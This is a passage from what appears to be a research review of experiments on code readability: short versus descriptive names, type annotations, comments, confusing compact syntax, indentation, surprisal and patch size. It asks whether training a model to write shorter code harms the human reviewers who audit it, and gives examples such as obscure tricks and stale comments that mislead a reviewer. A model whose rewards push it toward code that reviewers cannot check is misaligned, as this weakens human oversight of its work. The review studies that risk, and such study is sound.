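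The effect on accuracy varied between functions. Only three of the twelve individually showed a significant difference between the versions, and initials did not reduce accuracy in quicksort, a textbook sorting method that programmers can recognise from its structure. Confidence also fell, from 3.68 with full words to 3.07 with initials, so on average readers of the short names had some sense that they understood less.

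In the experiment mentioned earlier, Hofmeister and colleagues timed successful searches for defects. They recruited 72 professional C# developers with an average of 14 years' experience and asked each to find defects in three commented functions of 15 lines. One function used whole words such as `customer`, one used three-character abbreviations such as `cus`, and one used single letters in alphabetical order. All the defects were semantic, which means that the code ran but did the wrong thing. One function was supposed to collect the curly braces in a text. In Python, it would look roughly like this, first with letters and then with words:

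```python
def a(b):
    c = ["{", "}"]
    d = []
    for e in b:
        if e in c:
            c.append(e)
    return d

def find_braces(text):
    braces = ["{", "}"]
    found = []
    for character in text:
        if character in braces:
            braces.append(character)
    return found
```

Both versions add each match to the wrong list and return an empty one. In the second, `braces.append(character)` looks odd immediately, while in the first the reader has to remember what `c` and `d` are for to notice the mistake.

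The developers found 0.78 defects per minute when names were words, about 19% more than with abbreviations (0.65) or letters (0.66). The median time to find a defect was 85 seconds with words, 99 with abbreviations and 100 with letters, so both kinds of short name added about 15 seconds per function.

### Longer names and larger programs

*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether names with more words help even more. It compared short names, mostly single words such as `input` and `capitalize`, with descriptive compounds such as `notConverted` and `capitalizeFirstLetter`. The analysis covered 88 Java developers, most with a student background, whose median age was 23. They looked for one defect in each of four 27-line classes. The developers could see only seven lines at a time, which let the researchers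 record how they moved through the code.

With compound names, participants found semantic defects about 14% faster, or 29.5 seconds sooner, and changed reading direction 24% less often. The evidence for the gain in speed is thin, because p was 0.048, just under the usual threshold, and naming explained about 2% of the variation in times. Names made no difference when the defect was a syntax error. This fits the second prediction, because a reader can spot a syntax error such as a missing bracket without knowing what the code is for.

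The number of failed attempts did not depend on the names. However, Schankin and colleagues had excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts or ten minutes to find a defect, and those people are the most like a reviewer who gives up and approves the code. The remaining participants rarely failed under either naming style, so we can learn little about missed defects from the comparison.

In an exploratory analysis, the more experienced half of participants finished in 160 seconds with compound names and 208 with short ones. The less experienced half were only about 12 seconds faster with compound names, which could easily be chance. Schankin and colleagues caution that testing each group separately can't establish that the two groups differ. Lawrie and colleagues found what looks like the reverse: initials caused more trouble for people who were less comfortable with the programming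 languages. The two findings are compatible, because someone who struggles with the language may depend heavily on having any words at all, while using the extra words in `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase` may take experience.

The main negative result comes from *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code*, by Scanniello, Risi and colleagues. In four experiments, 100 participants repaired faults in whole programs of 202 to 1,388 lines. Some programs had only abbreviated names, others had only full-word names, and none had comments. The researchers found no difference in how long the repairs took or how correct and complete they were.

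| Experiment | Length of code | Short names tested | Effect on speed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrie and colleagues | 8–36 lines | Initials and common abbreviations | No comparison | Initials worse, abbreviations about as good as words |
| Hofmeister and colleagues | 15 lines | Letters and three-character abbreviations | Both slower than words | No comparison |
| Schankin and colleagues | 27 lines | Single words | Slower than compounds | None found |
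| Scanniello and colleagues | 202–1,388 lines | Abbreviations | None found | None found |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Scanniello and colleagues did not test single letters, so the results disagree only about abbreviations, and the experiments used different kinds. Lawrie and colleagues mostly used conventional ones, such as `cnt` for "count" and `len` for "length", which programmers read almost as words. The meaning of an abbreviation like `mobNum`, from one of the programs Scanniello and colleagues used, is also easy to guess. Hofmeister and colleagues cut every name to three characters, which can produce unfamiliar names.

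The type of fault probably matters too. Scanniello and colleagues planted 24 faults by making small mechanical changes, such as replacing an operator, altering a number or removing a `return`. Only four of the faults were swaps of one variable for another. Good names make a swapped variable easy to notice, as in the braces example, but they help much less with a wrong number. In a long program, a developer also spends time finding the relevant part and following it from function to function, so a few extra seconds per name may make little difference to the total time.

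The participants also differed. Students made up 84 of the 100 people in these four experiments, whereas Hofmeister and colleagues tested professionals. If the benefit of good names grows with experience, a sample of mostly students would tend to hide it. Scanniello and colleagues also observed six professional developers, who worked more methodically and looked at more of the surrounding code when the names were abbreviated. They rarely expanded the abbreviations. This extra care could cancel out some of the harm if the reader has time for it.

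*Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) compared a compound expression with the same calculation split into steps, whose results had either meaningful or meaningless names. For several functions, the steps with meaningless names took participants about as long as the compound expression, so splitting up a calculation seems to help little if the names are meaningless. For another function, the steps with meaningless names took about as long as the well-named steps. Correctness did not always follow the same pattern as time.

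### Names that mislead

A short name can be better than a long one if the long one is wrong. In an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson, participants read functions with either their original variable names or `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), three of the functions took about as long to understand in either version, and all the mistakes came from people who had seen the original names, which the programmers had presumably meant to be helpful.

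Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately misleading names in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. They gave 50 computer science undergraduates short Python and JavaScript functions and asked them to predict the output for a given input. Some functions kept their original variable names, some had meaningless names, and some had plausible names taken from unrelated code. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

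| Language | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 43% (29 of 67) | 21% (10 of 47) | 26% (16 of 61) |
| Python | 38% (24 of 64) | 53% (31 of 59) | 50% (30 of 60) |

Losing the original names halved the rate of correct answers in JavaScript but seemed to raise it in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to guess quickly, and that students traced the code more carefully without them. In one Python task, students who saw the original names tended to get the words in the output right but overlook that the function returned them as a list.

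The improvement may also be due to chance. A rough significance test that treats every answer as independent gives p = 0.015 for the difference between original and meaningless names in JavaScript, and p = 0.09 in Python. Both figures are too optimistic, because each student answered twelve questions. The Python result also isn't evidence for short names, because the meaningless names had the form `var_bc5a`, which is longer than `letter`, the name it replaced in one function. The experiment removed the names' meaning, and students took about a minute longer on the altered functions than on the originals, which averaged 140 seconds.

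Response times for the code with misleading names are more useful for judging the danger to an auditor. In both languages, students who answered correctly with these names had generally taken longer than those who answered wrongly, whereas with the other versions correct answers tended to be faster. The most likely explanation is that quick readers believed the names. Reviewers who did the same would have no warning of their mistake, unlike the students who read initials, whose confidence fell.

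In a survey of research scientists reported in *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025), the most common naming problem was names that were too short or cryptic, which 40 people selected, compared with 29 for inaccurate names. This may simply be because cryptic names are easier to notice than inaccurate ones, which can cause trouble without the reader realizing it.

Shortening can also make an accurate name misleading. If a model shortens `price_excluding_tax` to `price`, the new name would pass most style guides, but a reader may assume that the price includes tax. The single letter `p` would be less pleasant to read but would not encourage that mistake.

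### The short names a model is likely to choose

None of these experiments used names from a brevity-tuned model, so their relevance depends on what the training rewards. A reward for fewer characters favours single-letter names, and the results of Lawrie and colleagues and of Hofmeister and colleagues give good reason to expect slower reading and some loss of understanding. A reward for fewer tokens favours cutting compound names down to single words, since a common word often uses no more tokens than a single letter. Schankin and colleagues tested that change and found a modest loss of speed and no measurable loss of accuracy.

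Even a model that mostly uses single-letter names would probably use better ones than some experiments did. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) cites research, including work by Beniamini and colleagues, showing that single letters can carry meaning. For example, programmers conventionally use `i` for a loop counter. Hofmeister and colleagues assigned letters alphabetically, so their loop counter became `e`, which even an experienced C# developer would find strange. Their result may therefore overstate the harm from the single letters that a programmer, or a model trained on programmers' code, would normally use.

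Outside such conventions, a reader is unlikely to recover a lost name. Alpern and colleagues reproduced earlier experiments in which developers named the variables in a program, and confirmed that two developers were unlikely to pick the same name for the same thing. One reader might take `s` for "status", another for "state" or "sum". In the same research, participants who learned to choose the concepts first, then words for them, and then a way to combine the words produced names that outside judges considered better. Telling people only that longer names are better did not have this effect. *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names* (2025) summarises work on memory for names by Feitelson and colleagues, who concluded that short names with focused information are probably best. Length seems to matter mainly because a name needs enough characters to convey information.

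### Type annotations

Experiments on type annotations are harder to interpret, because in many languages the annotations also allow a machine to find errors. In a statically typed language such as Java, the compiler checks before the program runs that every value has the right type. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) compared Java with Groovy, a closely related language in which programmers can leave the types out. Thirty-three participants, mostly students, completed nine tasks in each language. The researchers measured how long participants took to pass all the tests for a task, so the results concern speed only.

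Java was faster in six of the nine tasks. Its advantage was largest when participants had to repair type errors. In one such task, the median time was 116 seconds in Java and 750 in Groovy, but much of that difference must come from Java's compiler, which detects type errors automatically. Java also helped in four of the five tasks that required participants to work out which unfamiliar classes to use. It gave no consistent benefit in the two tasks that involved semantic errors, which reviewers most need to find because a compiler won't report them. In those two tasks, participants were faster in whichever language they used second.

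Two experiments separate the effect of reading type annotations from the effect of automatic type checking. Hanenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Prechelt and Tichy in which 34 people worked with annotated C programs, with or without automatic checks on the arguments of function calls. The checks saved time in one of the two tasks. Another experiment, with 20 participants, tested type names without any checking. The names helped developers use an unfamiliar library faster, but a single wrong type name made them slower than having no type names. False information in variable names was likewise more harmful than missing information.

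The most direct evidence on readers comes from *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (Flint, Dyer and Sharif, 2026), which tracked the eye movements of 22 participants, mainly undergraduates, as they read TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional types. Each participant summarised four programs and tried to locate a bug in each of four others. Some programs had type annotations and some did not. Participants did not look at the relevant lines more often or for longer when those lines contained annotations, and they rarely went back to them.

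Accuracy was about the same with and without annotations. Participants gave correct summaries in 28 of 44 cases in both conditions. They picked the right line to fix in 9 of 44 cases with annotations and 12 of 44 without, and correctly explained the bug in 16 cases with annotations and 15 without. Yet 23 of the 26 participants said that annotations helped them understand code. There were too few observations to rule out an effect of ten percentage points, in either direction, on finding the right line. Two of the four bugs were also so difficult that only one person found the right line in either, so annotations had little chance to help.

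Leaving types out even helps with some tasks. *Readability of anonymous inner classes and lambda expressions* (2023) discusses work in which Hanenberg and Mehlhorn asked people to count the parameters in short pieces of Java. Lambda expressions, which are compact unnamed functions, took up to 35% less time to read without type annotations. But counting parameters is more like looking for a missing bracket than deciding whether a function is correct. It doesn't require knowing the types, so the annotations are only extra text to read past.

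A model that deletes annotations would therefore probably do little direct harm to readers as long as the names are informative. In `total_paid`, the annotation `: list` adds little to the plural `invoices`, but it would help more beside a parameter called `v`. Hanenberg and colleagues removed hints about types from the variable names, which probably increased Java's advantage in their experiment. A character reward encourages a model to both shorten names and delete annotations, which could harm readers more than experiments on either change alone suggest.

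Deleting type annotations also weakens the automatic checks that catch some defects. Flint and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues, who added annotations to JavaScript code with 400 known bugs and found that type checkers could detect 60 of them. If a team relies on a type checker, removing annotations may leave its reviewers with more defects to find, even if the code is no harder to read.

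### Comments

Comments can give a reader information that would take a long time to work out from the code. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) describes an experiment with labels that named the algorithms in a program. Participants completed four exercises in understanding and maintaining code. The group given the labels scored higher on comprehension but was not faster, so a study that recorded only time would have missed the benefit. Börstler and Paech also varied comments in an experiment, but in combination with method chains, which are a form of compact syntax.

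The result may not extend to comments other than labels. A comment that restates the next line probably adds nothing, but the note about euros in `total_paid` supplies a fact that the code doesn't contain. A reward for shorter code gives a model the same credit for deleting either comment if they are equally long.

Comments that state what code is supposed to do are especially useful in an audit, because finding a semantic defect means comparing the intended behaviour with the actual behaviour. The classes in Schankin and colleagues' study began with such comments, and participants spent 11% to 14% of their time on them. Without such a comment, a reviewer must work out the intended behaviour from the names, the tests or the pull request description. Scanniello and colleagues cite an observational study in which professional developers preferred to work from the code and its names instead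 of the comments. This suggests that deleting comments does more damage when the names are also short.

A false comment could mislead readers from the start, as a false variable name or type name could. Training a model to delete comments would remove some false ones along with the useful ones. Training it to make small patches could leave more false comments, because changing code can make a nearby comment untrue. For example, a patch that switches invoices from euros to dollars changes fewer lines if it leaves `# Amounts are in euros` in place, but the next reviewer then starts out believing the amounts are in euros.

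## Compact syntax and removed layout

Shortening names and removing comments takes information away from readers, while compact syntax usually keeps the information but requires readers to know more of the language's rules. For example, `a and b or c` is clear to someone who remembers that Python applies `and` before `or`. Whether such code burdens readers depends on how often they get these rules wrong, which researchers have tested by studying one small pattern at a time.

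### Atoms of confusion

An atom of confusion is a very small code pattern that makes programmers misjudge what code does more often than an equivalent pattern. To identify one, experimenters write two tiny programs that behave identically, one with the suspect pattern and one without it. Participants write down what they think each program prints. If they make more mistakes with one version, the cause must be the way it is written. A typical pair in the language C looks like this:

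```c
V1 = V2++;

V1 = V2;
V2 += 1;
```

The `++` operator adds one to `V2`, but only after `V1` has received the old value. A reader who thinks `V1` receives the new value will predict the wrong output for the compact version.

*Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) tested 19 patterns this way with 73 participants. The researchers took the patterns from winning programs in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants try to write the most confusing program they can. Fifteen patterns caused significantly more mistakes than their plainer equivalents. The effect sizes ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, which the researchers equate with gaps of 10 and 60 percentage points in correct answers.

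The most confusing pattern, writing numbers in base eight, makes code longer. In C, a leading zero marks a number as base eight, so `013` means 11 and is one character longer than `11`. Preprocessor instructions in the middle of a statement, with an effect size of 0.47, also add text. `1["abc"]`, at 0.23, is legal and the same length as the usual `"abc"[1]`. We therefore can't use the whole list to predict what brevity training would produce.

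*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) adapted the experiment to Java and tested 14 patterns on 132 computer science students. Most of those who described their background were in their first year. The table shows the results of both experiments for eight patterns that clearly shorten code.

| Pattern | Compact example | Effect size in C | Wrong in Java, compact | Wrong in Java, longer |
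|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment used as a value | `V1 = V2 = 3` | 0.42 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Logic used as control flow | `V1 && F2();` | 0.41 | 22 of 27 | 8 of 28 |
| Increment after use | `V1 = V2++` | 0.34 | 17 of 31 | 3 of 35 |
| Conditional operator | `V2 = (V1==3)?2:V2` | 0.23 | 6 of 29 | 0 of 27 |
| Increment before use | `V1 = ++V2` | 0.16 | 17 of 34 | 10 of 37 |
| Omitted parentheses | `2 - 4 / 2` | 0.14 | 4 of 18 | 1 of 32 |
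| Omitted braces | `if (V) F(); G();` | 0.14 | 13 of 32 | 4 of 31 |
| Number used as a condition | `if (4 % 2)` | 0.10 | Not tested | Not tested |

Logic can serve as control flow because `&&` ("and") skips its right-hand side when the left-hand side is false. The example therefore calls `F2` only if `V1` is true, as an `if` statement would. The conditional operator chooses between two values, here 2 if `V1` equals 3 and the current value of `V2` otherwise.

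Langhout and Aniche report that students' odds of making a mistake were 2.7 to 56 times higher with seven of the 14 patterns. Odds are the number of wrong answers per right answer, so these ratios are larger than the increases in error rates. For logic used as control flow, the odds ratio is 11, but the error rate rose less than threefold, from 29% to 81%. The figure of 56 comes from code without indentation or braces, which 17 of 33 students got wrong, compared with none of 26 for the normal version. A ratio to zero has no finite value, so the researchers added half an answer to each count. The resulting confidence interval runs from 3 to 999, so the effect is clearly large, but the data don't give a precise estimate of its size.

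The conditional operator was not among the seven, but the gap in error rates was 21 percentage points, almost the same as in the C experiment. An exact test on the Java counts gives p = 0.02, although that test treats every answer as independent and does not correct for testing 14 patterns. The Java experiment was probably too small to show whether the results for the two languages differ.

Students also compared the two versions of some programs side by side and said which was more confusing. Their answers did not reliably match their mistakes. When the compact version omitted braces, 28 of 30 found it more confusing. When it used logic as control flow, only 20 of 36 did, and ten found the longer version more confusing. Only five of 18 found the base-eight number more confusing, though 16 of 20 had misread such numbers. A readability rating like the one in the ShortCoder study could therefore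 miss some of the patterns that mislead readers most.

Small confusing patterns also make longer code harder to follow. In a second experiment, Gopstein and colleagues gave 43 people four contest-winning programs, with the layout and names standardised. Some people received a version with the confusing patterns removed. They were five times as likely to predict the whole output correctly, half as likely to lose their place, and a quarter as likely to give up. Contest entries contain far more of these patterns than ordinary code, so the benefit in a normal pull request would be much smaller.

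### What a correct prediction shows

A reader can predict a program's output correctly without understanding the code. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020), 14 programmers, nine of them professionals, explained their reasoning aloud as they worked through eight snippets each. Some reached the right answer with a wrong idea of what the code meant. Others made mistakes unrelated to the pattern under test.

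Python's `or` shows how this can happen. The expression `name or nickname` produces one of the two values, not true or false. A programmer who doesn't know this will still predict correctly what `if name or nickname:` does, and will make a mistake only when the program stores the result and uses it later. An experiment that tested `or` only in `if` conditions would miss the misconception, but an auditor might well encounter code that stores the result.

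Unrelated mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, matter less when comparing the two versions. If people make them equally often in both, both error rates rise and the gap stays about the same. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which form is harder than of how many readers understand either one.

### Which results apply to Python

Several of the C patterns can't occur in Python, which has no `++` operator, preprocessor or braces around blocks. Python 3 also rejects `013` as a number. Other patterns work differently in Python. It allows `a = b = 1`, but an assignment inside a larger expression needs the `:=` operator. In C, assignments inside an `if` had an effect size of 0.64, perhaps because `if (a = 0)` looks like the comparison `if (a == 0)`. Python's `:=` is harder to mistake for `==`, so it probably causes less confusion.

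One compact form even has opposite meanings in the two languages:

```c
if (ready) load(); send();
```

```python
if ready: load(); send()
```

The C program always calls `send`, because the condition covers only the first call. The Python program calls `send` only when `ready` is true. Someone who reviews both languages could easily apply one language's rule to the other.

*Seeing confusion through a new lens* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on Python itself. The participants were 32 undergraduates who could program but had, on average, only seven months of experience with Python. They had two minutes to work out the output of each program and could try again after a wrong answer. All the programs were shorter than ten lines. An eye tracker recorded how long the students looked at the lines that differed between versions. The table gives the median time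 on those lines and the average number of attempts, with the compact version first.

| Compact version | Longer version | Seconds on those lines | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = b = 1` | `b = 1`, then `a = b` | 8.3 and 10.9 | 1.19 and 1.07 |
| `a = b if b == c else d` | Four-line `if`/`else` | 30.7 and 32.1 | 1.22 and 1.14 |
| `a += 1` | `a = a + 1` | 7.2 and 5.9 | 1.13 and 1.20 |
| `a % b` as a condition | `a % b != 0` | 26.4 and 17.3 | 1.42 and 1.18 |
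| `a and b or c` | `(a and b) or c` | 20.2 and 12.4 | 1.62 and 1.16 |
| `a != b` | `not a == b` | 16.3 and 20.3 | 1.37 and 1.25 |

Only three of these differences are statistically significant. Students spent less time on the chained assignment than on its longer equivalent, and they needed more time and more attempts when the parentheses were missing.

The first three rows correspond to rewriting rules in ShortCoder, and they offer little support for the second premise. The comparison may have favored chained assignment, because the longer version made students look up `b` to find the value of `a`. ShortCoder's rule replaces separate assignments of the same value, which don't require that step. The experiment also didn't test the dangerous case, in which chained assignment makes two names share one list.

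The result for the conditional expression is less reassuring than the times suggest, because da Costa and colleagues analysed only the programs that students solved. Seven of the 32 students failed to solve the compact version in time, compared with two of 32 for the longer version, though this difference could be chance (p is about 0.15). Da Costa and colleagues also cite an experiment by Oliveira and colleagues with students and professionals, which found no difference in time or correctness for the conditional operator. They report that when Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues studied such patterns in open-source projects, developers accepted pull requests with either form.

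The missing parentheses did the most harm. Removing one pair added about eight seconds to the time it took to read a single line. Python builds the same syntax tree with or without them, so a tool that restores only spacing and indentation would not put them back. ShortCoder removes parentheses only around a returned value, where they rarely help readers, but a reward for fewer characters or tokens would favour removing the helpful ones too.

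For the pair in the last row, da Costa and colleagues expected the shorter form to be clearer. Students' eyes moved back along the line about half as often with `a != b` as with `not a == b`, although the differences in time and attempts were not significant. Several students said that `not` confused them. A model that learned to write `a != b` instead would save a token and probably help its readers slightly.

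### Conditions and loops

Professionals can also do well with dense conditions. Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, had 220 professional programmers predict the output of short programs in an online game. Most of the programs tested whether a number fell into one of several ranges. The most compact version put the whole test on one line:

```c
if (x>0 && x<10 || x>20 && x<30 || x>40 && x<50)
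```

A much longer version made the same comparisons one at a time in nested `if` statements. The programmers took about as long to read either version, averaging 19 seconds for the single line and 17 for the nested version. But only 8% of answers about the single line were wrong, compared with 18% for the nested version. The researchers tested only whether the single line caused more errors, which gave p = 0.999. Testing in the opposite direction would give a p-value of about 0.001, which is strong evidence that the single line caused fewer errors.

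Compactness alone does not explain this result. Ajami and colleagues also wrote the test as two other single expressions, which grouped the comparisons differently, and these produced almost the same error rates as their nested equivalents. The successful version lists the ranges in numerical order and repeats the same simple form for each, so a reader who understands the first range can read the other two the same way. Programmers the researchers observed still said the nested versions were much easier, so their opinions again did not match their performance.

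Less experienced readers may not benefit in the same way. Experts often join conditions with "and" to make code easier to read. But in *Students’ Misunderstanding of the Order of Evaluation in Conjoined Conditions*, Wiese, Rafferty and Moseke found that students misunderstand how such conditions work. For example, `if i < len(prices) and prices[i] > 0` is safe because Python checks that position `i` exists before reading the price there. Someone who doesn't know this rule could reject the correct code or approve an unsafe version with the two conditions swapped.

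Programmers took an average of 41 seconds to understand versions of the range test that used a `for` loop, compared with 18 seconds for nested `if` statements, and made errors in 39% of answers instead of 21%. Some of the difficulty came from calculations with the loop's counter. ShortCoder replaces some loops with list comprehensions, and this result suggests that the effect depends on the original loop. Using `[2 * p for p in prices]` to replace a loop that steps through positions in the list removes the counter. Replacing a loop that already begins `for p in prices` removes much less, and the reader has to follow the same repetition in both cases.

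### Removing indentation

In Java, indentation is optional because braces can mark which statements belong together. Langhout and Aniche tested what happens when it is missing or wrong. With the braces in place, students made mistakes in only two of 33 answers. With the braces gone as well, they made mistakes in 17 of 33. The following lines show the problem:

```java
while (n > 0)
n--;
total++;
```

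The loop repeats only `n--`, and `total++` runs once after the loop ends. With no indentation to show this, a reader has to remember that a Java loop without braces covers exactly one statement.

The result for code with braces is only mildly reassuring, because two mistakes in 33 answers are compatible with a true error rate as high as 20%, and the programs were only a few lines long. Matching braces is much harder when several blocks are nested over a whole screen.

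The task also has to depend on the structure of the code. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* criticises an indentation experiment in which one question was whether all the variables in a 102-line program were global. Participants could answer from the variable definitions, without knowing which statements belonged to which loop. An experiment like this could find little benefit from indentation even if reviewers depend on it to follow the program's branches.

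An automatic formatter would indent `n--` under the loop and leave `total++` at the margin, showing the real structure even without braces. Python's mandatory indentation prevents the worst cases, but a model can still put several statements on one line, as in the earlier example with `load` and `send`.

### Slow readers and mistaken readers

Compact code can slow readers down, mislead them, or both, so neither reading time nor error rate can replace the other as a measure. Across the 40 programs that Ajami and colleagues tested, the correlation between average reading time and error rate was only 0.35, though it rose to 0.61 among the 11 programs that checked for the same three ranges.

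The clearest separation came from simple loops. Programmers expect a loop over a list to start at the first item and stop after the last. Ajami and colleagues changed the starting point or the limit in some loops, much as the second of these Python versions does:

```python
for i in range(len(prices)):
    total += prices[i]

for i in range(1, len(prices)):
    total += prices[i]
```

The second loop skips the first price. Programmers read the researchers' altered loops as quickly as the normal ones, in about 15 seconds, but the error rate rose from 23% to 39%. Loops that counted down instead of up took about 27% longer to read, but the increase in errors was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. One of the two countdown loops also had an unusual limit, which may account for some of the errors.

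Ajami and colleagues suggest that reading time reflects how difficult code is, while errors may reflect a mismatch with what the reader expected. Programmers can see that a countdown loop is unusual and take more care. When a familiar loop has an altered limit, they recognise the loop and overlook the one character that differs, which is worse for an auditor.

### Measuring surprise

Researchers can estimate how unexpected a piece of code is with a language model. The surprisal of a token is

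S = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gives to that token after reading everything before it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Some studies report perplexity instead, which for a single token is 1/p, or 2 to the power of S. For a longer passage, average perplexity is 2 to the power of the mean surprisal.

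*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and a model respond to confusing Java code, using perplexity to measure the model's response. In one example, moving a `--` operator into a larger expression raised the highest perplexity at that point from 1 to 555, or from 0 to about 9 bits of surprisal. Across 72 pairs of snippets, lines with atoms of confusion had higher perplexity than their plainer equivalents.

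The human data came from an earlier experiment by Bergum and colleagues, which recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 24 people as they read the same snippets. Abdelsalam and colleagues looked for an electrical response at the front of the head that appears 400 to 800 milliseconds after a reader's eyes land on something. In ordinary language, this response accompanies words that make sense but that the reader didn't expect. In the confusing snippets, the response was stronger where the model's perplexity was higher, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation was effectively zero (0.05) in the plain snippets.

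This link suggests that a model could help find code that surprises people, but models don't yet detect confusing code reliably. Abdelsalam and colleagues located 64% of the known atoms of confusion by searching for peaks in perplexity. However, the method flagged 112 places in the plain snippets and 115 in the confusing ones, so the number of flags is almost no help in judging which of two versions is more confusing.

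Casalnuovo and colleagues tested the link between perplexity and comprehension more directly by showing programmers snippets that did the same thing but differed in how predictable they were to a language model. Abdelsalam and colleagues report that the programmers answered questions about the less predictable snippets more slowly and less accurately.

This complicates the idea that surprise affects how many errors readers make but not how long they take. The effect probably depends on whether readers notice the surprise. Those who notice it slow down and may still get the answer wrong, while those who miss it, as with the altered loops, read at normal speed and misunderstand the code.

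Average perplexity can also mislead when one version of a program is shorter, because removing predictable tokens raises it. Suppose a ten-token line has a total surprisal of 20 bits, which gives a mean of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. If five predictable tokens that contribute 1 bit in total are removed and the others keep their surprisal, the mean rises to 3.8 bits and the perplexity to about 14. The line's total surprisal, or its highest token surprisal, would give a fairer comparison.

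### Familiar and unfamiliar shortcuts

If surprise causes much of the trouble, a compact form that programmers see every day should cause less of it than a rare one. Some of these patterns are far more common than others. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* found one of the 15 confirmed C patterns every 23 lines, on average, in 14 popular C and C++ projects. *Prevalence of ‘Atoms of Confusion’ in Open Source Java Systems* found one of 12 patterns every 4.8 lines in 13 Java projects. About three-quarters of these were expressions that relied on the order of operations instead of parentheses. Logic used as control flow appeared only once every 440,060 lines, or about a dozen times in all 13 projects.

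The Java students did worst on that very rare pattern, getting 81% of answers wrong, compared with 21% for the conditional operator. Frequency is not the only factor, since Python students struggled with missing parentheses even though programmers often leave them out. But people learn at school that multiplication comes before addition, not that `and` comes before `or`. Performance probably depends on whether readers have met the specific combination, not the general type of pattern.

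The common Java patterns don't seem to make projects noticeably buggier. *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* cites earlier research that linked atoms of confusion in C with more bugs and security vulnerabilities. *Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems* (2024) found no such effect in open-source Java projects. Developers sometimes removed conditional operators or added parentheses in the same changes that fixed bugs, but these edits did not contribute to the fixes. Both findings are about defect counts, which depend on the code's authors and tests as well as its reviewers.

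This makes a brevity-tuned model's choice of shortcut more important than the number of characters it saves. A reward for fewer characters encourages both `+=`, which almost every Python programmer knows, and `-~n*2` in place of `(n+1)*2`. The last two expressions give the same result for whole numbers, but `-~n*2` relies on a trick with binary arithmetic that few reviewers will have seen outside code golf. Researchers could look for such tricks by measuring the surprisal of the tuned model's output under the original, untuned model. The tuned model's own probabilities would work poorly for this, because training would have made the tricks more probable.

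However, other familiar shortcuts can hide a change in behaviour, as `+=` does with a list:

```python
limit = 10 if limit is None else limit

limit = limit or 10
```

Both lines supply a default of 10 when no limit is set. But Python treats zero as false, so the second also changes a limit of 0 to 10. Measuring surprisal would probably not reveal this difference, because `or` is a common way to supply a default.

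## When less code is easier to review

Shorter code gives reviewers less to read, which could offset any harm brevity training does to readability. The benefit could be large when a model pads its output. A reviewer has to read a duplicated helper function or an edit to an unrelated file before finding out that it wasn't needed. If training removes only such code, it saves reviewers time without removing anything they need.

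### Patch size and review outcomes

In records of past reviews, small patches mostly fared better than large ones. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Weißgerber, Neu and Diehl in which projects accepted small patches more often, and one by Ebert and colleagues in which long or tangled changes confused reviewers. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that Dos Santos and Nunes found reviews of larger patches less effective on every measure they used, and quotes Baum and colleagues as finding reviewers more effective on smaller changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Bosu and colleagues in which the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files.

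Most of this evidence is correlational, and patch size may be a proxy for other factors. Large patches tend to come from difficult tasks and are more likely to mix several purposes. Tao, Han and Kim concluded that reviewers reject large patches mainly because they contain unnecessary changes. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reports that size itself accounted for only 0.3% of rejections in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects.

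Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure of how well reviewers audit code, because an audit succeeds when the reviewer rejects bad code. Projects may accept more small patches because they are better, or because reviewers check them less carefully. Small patches receive fewer comments, which fits either explanation.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) comes closer to measuring missed defects because it looks at later bug fixes. It analysed 330,343 pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%, so going from two files to ten would roughly halve those odds. The study counted a file as having a latent bug if the next pull request to change it did so in a bug-fixing commit. By this measure, more than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files had a latent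 bug, compared with 35.1% in those of ten files and more than 59% in those of 20 or more.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that small pull requests are often quick fixes to troublesome files, which soon need fixing again. The measure is also crude, since it flags 57% of all files, many of which probably contained no defect a reviewer could have caught. The overall correlation with the number of files is only 0.017. The finding is weak evidence that the smallest changes are risky, but it does not support the idea that smaller changes are always safer.

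There is firmer evidence that reviewers become less attentive as they work through a long list of files. In a controlled experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last. Trimming patches could help if it removes whole files. The patch-trimming tool RECAP does this for some systems. SWE-agent's patches touched 38% more files than the developers' patches before trimming and 2% fewer afterwards. ShortCoder's rewriting rules only change code within a function, so a reviewer would still have to open as many files.

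### Size in readability models

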